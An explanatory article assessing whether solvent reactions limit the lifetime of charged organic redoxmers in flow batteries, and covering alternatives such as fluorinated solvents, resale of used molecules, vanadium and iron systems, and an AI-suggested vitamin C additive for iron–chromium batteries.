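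Extending the limit to other phenothiazines is reasonable, since they all have the sulfur atom to which a solvent fragment can bond, but it is less certain. Kaur and colleagues' research group had earlier studied phenothiazines in lithium-ion electrolytes and found that the substituent on the nitrogen can greatly affect stability. Some of the charged molecules lost this substituent, and what remained could link into chains. In others, the sulfur gained oxygen. These reactions can make a phenothiazine less durable than MPT.

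Chemists may also be able to make a more durable redoxmer, for example by placing bulky groups near the sulfur to keep solvent fragments away. Argonne's experiments couldn't test this because they all used the same redoxmer. Attanayake, Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *A stable, highly oxidizing radical cation*, modified phenothiazines at the ring positions opposite the nitrogen to raise the redox potential without the usual loss of stability. However, they wanted a reagent for oxidising other chemicals, and chemists can store a reagent as a dry salt. Charged MEEPT kept for weeks as a dry salt but still decayed in solution, so a compound that works well as a reagent would not be guaranteed to last long in a battery.

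The evidence is much weaker for organic redoxmers in general. Zhang and colleagues name three families as the most notable catholyte candidates: phenothiazines, dialkoxyarenes and cyclopropenium ions, which are built around a ring of three carbons. Argonne tested only one molecule from one of these families. That molecule was positively charged, whereas the molecules on the negative side of a battery carry extra electrons and react in other ways.

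JCESR found self-discharge in the high-potential catholytes it compared, which is some evidence that the problem is widespread. The general chemical argument also applies to other redoxmers, because they all need a solvent. But that argument predicts only that some reaction will occur, not how fast. If the energy barrier to the reaction differed by 11 or 12 kilojoules per mole between two redoxmers, the rates would differ a hundredfold.

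The team could test the broad claim with a smaller search, putting a charged dialkoxyarene and the redesigned Wurster's blue in about thirty of the same solvents. If acetonitrile and the three better solvents again ranked near the top, and the lifetimes were similar, the solvent's bonds would probably be setting the limit. If the ranking changed, the limit would depend on the particular pair of redoxmer and solvent, and a search with MPT alone could not reveal it.

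### What the dialkoxyarenes add

Argonne measured calendar life, which was a poor guide to cycle life among the eleven dialkoxyarenes that Zhang and colleagues studied. For example, the molecule with a methyl and an isopropyl group had a half-life of 213.5 hours in storage but lasted only nine cycles, or about three hours. Storage decay alone should have destroyed only about 1% of the charged molecules in that time.

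The correlation between the eleven molecules' rankings by half-life and by cycle life is 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Without the two benzyl compounds, which do badly on both measures, the correlation is −0.3. With so few molecules, neither figure is clearly different from zero.

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by three competing reactions. The first is neutralisation, or self-discharge, which shortens calendar life but hardly affects cycling.

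In the second reaction, one of the charged molecule's side groups breaks off from its oxygen as a positive ion. The rest of the molecule becomes a phenol or a quinone, neither of which can function as the original did. The ion then bonds to acetonitrile. The chemists found the resulting product, N-benzylacetamide, in the used liquid from the benzyl compounds, which fragment quickly.

The third reaction produces the film that fouls the electrode. Each of the eleven molecules has two bulky tert-butyl groups (a carbon with three methyl groups attached), which prevent other molecules from bonding to the ring. Occasionally one of these groups comes off, and the exposed ring can bond with others to form large, poorly soluble molecules.

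The clearest example is the cell with the methyl–ethyl molecule. Its charging voltage at first levelled off at about 1.0 V. With further cycling the voltage rose slowly, a second plateau began to form near 1.5 V, and at around cycle 300 the capacity suddenly dropped. The cell is unlikely to have failed because it ran out of redoxmer. Zhang and colleagues charged each cell to only half its theoretical capacity, so more than half the material would have had to disappear before the cell ran short.

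Not every result fits this account neatly. Replacing the remaining methyl group of the nine-cycle molecule with a second isopropyl group raised the cycle life to 210. It is hard to see why such a small change would slow fouling by a factor of more than 20. A faulty cell could also explain why the original molecule lasted only nine cycles.

Only neutralisation is likely to involve the solvent from the start. Fragmentation and the loss of tert-butyl groups begin inside the redoxmer, so chemists can try to prevent them by changing its structure. A perfectly unreactive solvent might have done little for the cell that failed after nine cycles. A solvent limit on calendar life would not determine how long every organic battery can run, because some will fail long before they reach it.

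The half-lives also depend strongly on the redoxmer. Leaving out the benzyl compounds, they range from 19.5 to 365 hours, almost a factor of 19, although the solvent and salt were the same throughout. This corresponds to a difference of about 7 kilojoules per mole in the barrier, nearly half the increase charged MPT would need to reach the ten-year target. All nine molecules have the same core and differ only in small side groups. If neutralisation by the solvent limits their half-lives, as Zhang and colleagues believe, that reaction is very sensitive to the redoxmer's structure.

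The statistical part of the study is much weaker than the chemistry, because a formula can easily fit so few molecules by luck. The formula for cycle life uses three descriptors and accounts for 96.7% of the variation, but fitting its three coefficients and a constant leaves only seven of the eleven measurements to test it. If the 100 available descriptors had been random numbers, two or three sets would fit this well by chance. The formula for half-lives fits more closely, but perhaps one search in three through random descriptors would find a set that good.

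Real descriptors overlap in what they measure, which makes chance fits somewhat less likely. Cross-validation is a strong safeguard against such fits only if Zhang and colleagues chose the descriptors again each time they left out a molecule. Otherwise, the molecule being tested has already influenced the choice.

The researchers base part of their case against the solvent on one of the three half-life descriptors, which measures how far the molecule extends in one direction. They suggest that it reflects how easily acetonitrile can reach the charged oxygen atoms, and they call it the most surprising of the three. An unexpected descriptor picked from 100 to fit eleven points could easily be due to chance.

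Their other evidence is better. They consider the salt's ions an unlikely source of the electrons, which leaves acetonitrile. They also found a product in which acetonitrile had replaced a tert-butyl group on the redoxmer. This shows that the two can react, but not that this reaction causes most of the neutralisation.

In the dialkoxyarene study, Zhang and colleagues cite Argonne's work on MPT to support their idea, and Robertson and Shkrob are authors of both. The study therefore cannot independently confirm that Argonne's mechanism is general. It makes the idea more plausible, but nobody has yet reported finding the oxygen counterpart of the sulfonium ion.

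### Redoxmers that have done better

Some phenothiazine cells have performed so well that a fundamental limit seems doubtful. *Concentration-dependent Cycling of Phenothiazine-based Electrolytes in Nonaqueous Redox Flow Cells* describes a cell with MEEPT at 1 mole per litre, far more concentrated than most laboratory solutions. The cell used 94% of the material and kept 89% of its capacity over 100 cycles, which took 435 hours. The cell was symmetric, with charged MEEPT on one side and neutral MEEPT on the other, so molecules could leak through the membrane without contaminating either side.

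The result also puts a lower bound on the half-life. A symmetric cell can deliver only as much charge as its charged molecules hold. If the 94% refers to the start of the test, the cell was still delivering 84% of its theoretical capacity at the end, so at least 84% of the charge must have survived. Unless someone replenished the liquid, the half-life was at least 1,700 hours. This agrees with the longer lifetime that Kaur and colleagues' test implies for MEEPT with the same negative ion, and suggests that charged molecules do not decay much faster when crowded.

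The MEEPT test is good evidence against a ceiling of 500 hours, but it does not show that phenothiazines can last for years. The test lasted only 435 hours, or about eighteen days. If the capacity kept falling at the same rate, it would reach 80% after about 35 days, far short of ten years. The symmetric cell also lacked a reactive negative side, which is the most difficult part of a real battery.

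The redesign of Wurster's blue is a more serious challenge, because it lengthened the half-life about 235 times without changing the solvent. Fang and colleagues raised the half-life from 16.5 hours to 230 by adding two phenyl groups, which are bulky rings of carbon, and to 162 by adding short ether chains instead. A molecule with both reached 2,295 hours, and lengthening the chains raised that to 3,882. The whole improvement corresponds to about 13.5 kilojoules per mole, more than the 11 still needed to reach the ten-year target.

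The likely reply is that Fang and colleagues slowed a different reaction. In the original compound, two charged molecules could exchange an electron, leaving one neutral and the other doubly charged, and the second then fell apart. The bulky groups that prevent this exchange might not stop a much smaller solvent molecule from reacting, so reaction with the solvent may be the next obstacle.

That reply explains why the redesign worked, but it doesn't support the claim of a universal limit on stability. Whatever effect acetonitrile has on the new compound, neutralising half of it takes at least 3,882 hours. The new compound has a phenylenediamine core similar to the original's, with nitrogen atoms and no sulfur, so a sulfonium ion can't form there.

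The redesigned molecule's low energy is a better objection. Its oxidation potential is roughly 0.3 V below that of MEEPT, which makes it a weaker oxidant and should make it less likely to attack the solvent. Fang and colleagues couldn't find a stable partner that would give a full battery more than 1 V, so they used 2,1,3-benzothiadiazole, whose charged form is highly reactive. That cell lost capacity steadily over 160 cycles, which they attribute mainly to the negative side.

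The 94% capacity retention of their symmetric cell over 7,300 cycles is also compatible with substantial self-discharge. At the test current, the cell used only about 69% of its theoretical capacity, so it could lose nearly a third of its charge before running short. A half-life of 162 days would mean a 32% loss over the 90-day test. In a stronger solution, at half a mole per litre, a similar cell kept 92.5% of its capacity over 32.5 days. At that rate, it would fall to 80% in about three months.

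If low energy explains the long life of the redesigned Wurster's blue, the limit is on the combination of voltage and lifetime. *Fluorination Enables Simultaneous Improvements of a Dialkoxybenzene-Based Redoxmer* cites work consistent with this idea, in which a lower-potential cyclopropenium lasted 150 cycles and the higher-potential ones lasted fewer than 50. But the paper's own molecule, ANL-C46, does not fit this pattern.

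ANL-C46 has a potential 0.41 V higher than its relative without fluorine, equivalent to about 40 kilojoules per mole. If the reaction barrier had been lower by just a tenth of that, ANL-C46 would have had a half-life of about 33 hours, compared with 162.5 for its relative. Its half-life was actually 275.8 hours, so voltage and lifetime can improve together, at least up to a point.

Calculations in the same paper indicate that fluorine makes it much harder for the molecule to lose a side group. The loss requires only about 7 kilojoules per mole of free energy without fluorine, but about 145 in ANL-C46. The easiest way to break ANL-C46 is to remove a proton, which requires 53. A defender of the limit could still argue that the solvent reaction remains and that 275.8 hours is less than twelve days.

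Tests in a full battery give that reply some support. With 2,1,3-benzothiadiazole on the negative side, ANL-C46 gave a cell voltage of 2.67 V. The paper reports that 83% of the capacity remained after 50 cycles, but the capacities it lists, 7.38 and 6.36 milliampere-hours, give 86%. Either way, the capacity faded faster per cycle than in an earlier cell that used the fluorine-free molecule with the same negative-side material. The paper's tentative explanation is that charged ANL-C46, as a stronger oxidant, reacts more vigorously with the molecules from the negative side.

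## What the result changes for battery research

Battery researchers can act on Argonne National Laboratory's result without first settling whether the limit is fundamental. If charged organic molecules are unlikely to last for years in any common solvent, there may be better uses for both the solvents and the molecules. Argonne proposes trying the most stable solvents in sodium-ion and lithium-metal batteries. It also proposes using organic liquids in grid batteries for a limited time and then repurposing them, for example as herbicides.

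### Sodium-ion and lithium-metal batteries

A sodium-ion battery works like a lithium-ion one, but with sodium ions moving between the electrodes. A lithium-metal battery has a negative electrode of lithium metal, which stores more energy than graphite of the same weight. In both, the solvent touches a positive electrode that strongly attracts electrons when the battery is fully charged. If the solvent gives up electrons there, it breaks down, and the products can clog the electrode or form gas.

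The problem is harder for sodium-ion batteries because sodium metal has a potential about 0.3 V above that of lithium metal. A sodium cell therefore needs a positive electrode with a potential that much higher to give the same voltage. Dong (2026) cites this shift as a reason why sodium-ion electrolytes must resist oxidation especially well.

There is some reason to expect the MPT results to carry over to batteries. In the simplest version of the MPT reaction, two charged molecules remove two electrons and a hydrogen ion from a solvent molecule. In *Networks of Electrochemical Oxidation of Common Lithium-Ion Battery Solvents*, Rynearson, Liu and colleagues argue that an electrode removes the same particles whatever its surface is made of. Working at Argonne, they oxidised three common carbonate solvents on platinum and tracked the products by NMR. One of the products also forms on the metal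 oxides in real batteries. Some of the best solvents in the MPT tests are already used in high-voltage batteries, which is further evidence that the ranking is relevant to batteries but also makes the proposal less novel.

But charged MPT is a much weaker oxidant than the positive electrode of a high-energy battery. Its potential is about 3.5 V relative to lithium metal, while the electrode often reaches 4.3 V or more. The extra 0.8 V corresponds to 77 kilojoules per mole of electrons, so the electrode can drive reactions that charged MPT cannot, and a solvent that survives charged MPT may still fail in the battery.

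The electrode's surface can also attack the solvent in ways that a dissolved molecule cannot. *Reactivity of Cyclic and Linear Alkyl Carbonates with Reactive Oxygen Species* (Rinkel, Mohanakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes how reactive oxygen from the electrode's crystal lattice oxidises carbonates. Two of Argonne's three best solvents are carbonates, and the MPT test does not measure this reaction.

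The test could also reject a solvent that would work well in a battery. When a solvent breaks down on an electrode, the products sometimes form a thin film that protects the rest of the liquid. No such film can form around MPT in solution. Ma, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular Structure Optimization of Fluorinated Ether Electrolyte*, made ethers in which each end carbon carries one fluorine and two hydrogens. Given its bond strengths, such a molecule should be fairly easy for charged MPT to attack. Yet 4.4 V lithium-ion cells with an electrolyte based on one of these ethers kept 76% of their capacity after 300 cycles, while cells with a standard carbonate electrolyte kept 56% after 200.

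A battery solvent must also withstand the negative electrode, which pushes electrons into it. Dong attributes the short life of some sodium-ion cells to carbonate electrolytes reacting with sodium metal that forms on the negative electrode. Acetonitrile is a clearer example because it did well in the MPT tests but reacts with lithium metal.

Robertson told Canter, for an article published in July 2026, that her next project would measure how well sodium-ion electrolytes resist oxidation and check whether they decompose by a different mechanism. If they do, the MPT ranking will be a poor guide to which solvents to try. Rynearson and colleagues plan to study solvent mixtures and additives over the next few years, and then real electrode materials. They chose single solvents on platinum to keep the chemistry simple, but still found branching networks of products that kept reacting after the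 current stopped.

### Obstacles to the three best solvents

Robertson is not sure the three solvents that beat acetonitrile are "even viable candidates". She told Canter they may not meet the physical and economic requirements.

Solvent price matters a great deal in a flow battery because the battery contains so much solvent. At 3 V, with one mole per litre of redoxmer on each side, a battery needs about 12 litres of positive liquid per kilowatt-hour, and about 10 of those litres are solvent. Many fluorinated solvents weigh around 1.5 kilograms per litre, so every $10 per kilogram in the solvent's price would add about $150 per kilowatt-hour of storage for the positive side alone. For comparison, Lu Zhang (2019), in *Organic Avenue to Redox Flow Batteries*, put the leading flow batteries of the time at $550 to $650 per kilowatt-hour. A lithium-metal battery uses far less liquid for the same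 energy, so an expensive solvent would add less to its cost.

Fluorine can also make a liquid conduct less well. It draws electrons away from the oxygen atoms that normally surround the salt's positive ions, so more of those ions stay paired with negative ones. The best-conducting ether that Ma and colleagues made conducted only about half as well at room temperature as a standard carbonate electrolyte. The problem may be worse in the fully fluorinated anhydride, which might not dissolve enough salt or redoxmer to be useful.

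Fluorinated electrolytes also raise concerns about PFAS, the persistent fluorinated chemicals. Ma and colleagues point out that almost all the fluorinated solvents proposed for lithium-ion batteries may count as PFAS, and that such electrolytes may never reach the market even if they solve the technical problems. They add that 3M and other companies have announced cuts to production of fluorinated compounds. The PFAS definition they use covers molecules with fully fluorinated carbon groups. The anhydride would very probably meet that definition, but a carbonate with a single fluorine, such as fluoroethylene carbonate, would not.

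Some sodium-battery researchers are already trying to do without fluorine. Dong's group has published a design for high-voltage sodium-metal batteries with non-fluorinated solvents. *A Low-Cost, Fluorine-Free Electrolyte for Improved Sodium Batteries* (2026) describes electrolytes based on borate salts. Cells with one of these electrolytes kept just over half their capacity after 700 cycles, which is modest, but they started with no sodium metal on the negative side and so had little spare sodium.

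These drawbacks would be easier to accept if the new solvents were far better than acetonitrile, but how much better they are has not been reported. Even if they doubled the half-life to 1,000 hours, the liquid would still lose 1.7% of its charge a day, and few operators would pay much for that improvement.

### Using the liquid for a few years and then selling it

The second proposal is to recover some of the redoxmer's value once it wears out. This would pay only if someone bought the used molecule for at least the cost of separating it from the solvent, the salt and its own breakdown products.

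By a rough calculation, a redoxmer that lasts three years can match the yearly cost of one that lasts ten only if the recovered material sells for nearly the price of new material. Zhang assumed a cost of $5 per kilogram for organic flow-battery chemicals. At that price, ignoring interest, the ten-year redoxmer costs 50 cents per kilogram a year. Suppose the three-year redoxmer also costs $5, and after three years the operator can recover 90% of it and purify it for $1 per kilogram. To match 50 cents a year, the operator must get back $3.50 of the original $5, which requires a selling price of about $4.90 per kilogram. If no ten-year redoxmer exists, the real competitor is a metal such as vanadium, and a lower selling price might be enough.

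The idea therefore makes most sense for a chemical that factories already produce in bulk for another market. The battery would use the chemical before it is sold there. That market would have to be large, because a one-gigawatt-hour battery running at 3 V would contain about 2,700 tonnes of a molecule the size of MPT, and all of it would come up for sale at about the same time.

The closest thing to a test is *Spatially Constrained Organic Diquat Anolyte for Stable Aqueous Flow Batteries* (2018), in which researchers at Argonne and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory showed that the common weedkiller diquat works on the negative side of a water-based flow battery. According to JCESR, the cells ran for more than 1,000 cycles and lost 0.016% of their capacity per cycle, or about 15% over 1,000 cycles. JCESR argues that existing factories and the secondary market for diquat would greatly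 reduce its lifetime cost.

Those experiments tested diquat as a battery material. Nobody appears to have tested its resale, which would mean taking diquat out of a worn battery, cleaning it and showing that it still meets herbicide standards. Regulation is another risk, since the European Union withdrew its approval of diquat in 2018.

MPT would be harder to resell. Diquat is already dissolved in water, which is how farmers spray it, but MPT would come out of the tank mixed with an organic solvent and a lot of salt. MPT's parent compound, phenothiazine, was once a livestock dewormer and is still used to stop acrylic acid from polymerising in storage. The chemical industry therefore seems a more likely buyer than farmers, if MPT works as well as phenothiazine.

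Repairing the molecules inside the battery might be better than selling them. In 2019 Harvard's *New organic flow battery brings decomposing molecules back to life* described a way to do this with anthraquinones, a family of molecules used in water-based flow batteries. One experiment recovered 70% of the lost capacity, and avoiding overcharging extended the lifetime 40-fold. For charged MPT, the equivalent repair would be making the solvent fragment leave the sulfonium ion. Some of the ions already lose it without help, so it would be worth looking for a way to speed this up.

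### Organic cells without a membrane

Other researchers have kept organic solvents but removed the membrane. Canter describes a battery in which the two liquids don't mix, so the lighter anolyte floats on the denser catholyte. The battery retained more than 99% of its capacity after 22 days of operation.

If the loss was 1% every 22 days and continued at that rate, the battery would fall to 80% of its original capacity after about sixteen months. It could last much longer, because "more than 99%" sets only an upper limit on the loss. The design removes an expensive part and reduces the mixing of the two redoxmers, but it doesn't address the reaction Argonne studied, because each layer still consists of charged molecules in a solvent.

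### Organic molecules in water

Hydrogen is much harder to abstract from water than from an organic solvent. Water's oxygen–hydrogen bonds have a strength of about 497 kilojoules per mole, nearly 100 more than acetonitrile's carbon–hydrogen bonds. However, batteries that use water as the solvent have a lower voltage.

The most successful water-based organic batteries pair an anthraquinone with ferrocyanide, an iron compound, in an alkaline solution. *Revealing and Mitigating Crossover-Driven Side Reactions in Ferrocyanide-Based Redox Flow Batteries* reports that they have the best capacity retention in the field and that commercialisation has begun on a small scale. Anthraquinones also have the advantage of storing two electrons per molecule, according to *High Energy Density Anthraquinone-Based Redox Flow Batteries*.

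These batteries use an organic molecule on the negative side, and finding a durable one for the positive side is still difficult in water. Wu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Potential Phenoxazine Sulfonate Posolyte for Aqueous Zinc–Organic Flow Batteries*, tested a close relative of the phenothiazines with oxygen in place of sulfur. Their cell lost 32% of its capacity in 96.5 hours, about five times slower than with the group's previous compound. Part of the loss came from molecules leaking through the membrane. The rest came from side reactions, and the chemists found that chloride ions from the salt had attached to the molecule's rings. Changing the solvent to water had not protected the charged molecule, because the salt could react with it.

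### Vanadium and iron

Vanadium ions can't decompose the way organic molecules can, and vanadium batteries already operate at a much larger scale than organic ones. China's largest began full commercial operation in Xinjiang in June 2026, according to 央视网's *我国规模最大全钒液流电池储能电站转入商业运行* (2026), a report from the website of China's state broadcaster. It can deliver 200 megawatts for five hours, or one gigawatt-hour, and stores power from a solar farm next to it. At 25 to 30 watt-hours per litre, storing that much energy takes 33 to 40 million litres of liquid. Low energy density is the main weakness that organic solvents were supposed to fix, but it evidently doesn't rule out large batteries where there is plenty of room.

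Vanadium has drawbacks too. China has 72% of the world's capacity for making vanadium products, which may worry buyers elsewhere. In the cold, some of the vanadium can come out of solution and reduce the battery's capacity (Chinese Academy of Sciences, *Scientists Reveal Origin of Low-Temperature Instability in Vanadium Flow Battery Electrolytes*, 2026).

Iron is far cheaper and more abundant. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *6,000 Cycles, No Decay* (2026) describes an alkaline battery with iron compounds on both sides that ran for more than 6,000 cycles without losing capacity. At one cycle a day, 6,000 cycles would take more than sixteen years, but laboratory cycles are usually much shorter than a day, so the result is better evidence of cycle life than of calendar life.

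### Vitamin C in iron–chromium batteries

An AI system has also helped improve a metal-based battery already in use. Iron–chromium batteries contain cheap metals dissolved in acid, but they lose capacity, mainly because the reaction at the chromium electrode is not fully reversible. In *苏氨酸提升铁铬液流电池循环稳定性与抑制析氢的研究*, 张, 牛 and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the problem by adding the amino acid threonine.

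In late 2025 an AI agent developed by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and China University of Petroleum in Beijing suggested vitamin C instead. *AI提出给电池加维生素C，打破人类思维定式，助我国科学家取得突破* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news outlet 上观新闻, reports that the agent searched hundreds of thousands of substances and ranked vitamin C first by linking molecular properties and experimental evidence scattered through the scientific literature. The researchers were doubtful, but their experiments showed that the additive worked. They then used several rounds of AI suggestions and laboratory tests to adjust the amount of vitamin C, the ratio of iron to chromium and the other ingredients.

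By November 2026 the new recipe was in use at storage stations in Lankao, in Henan province, and Huiyang, in Guangdong. The reported gains are 5% more storage capacity, a 3.5% improvement in the energy efficiency of the cell stacks and 20% lower cost. These figures are for the whole recipe, so they don't show how much vitamin C contributed. The extra capacity alone would cut the cost per kilowatt-hour by less than 5%, so most of the saving must have come from elsewhere.

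The researchers' explanation is that vitamin C, an antioxidant, keeps the dissolved metals in the right state of charge, while its oxygen-containing groups affect the reactions at the electrode. It is less clear how long the vitamin C lasts, because the charged positive liquid contains a form of iron that can oxidise it. Operators may have to replenish it, or its breakdown products may contribute to the effect.

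Zhou Tianhang, one of the project's leaders, said the discovery broke with researchers' habits of thought. The leap was perhaps smaller than that suggests, because *Glycine as an effective electrolyte additive* (邱, 周 and colleagues, 2025), which Zhou co-wrote, had already shown that another small biological molecule improved the cycling of iron–chromium batteries. Still, the agent's suggestion went from a ranked list to use in working power stations in about a year.
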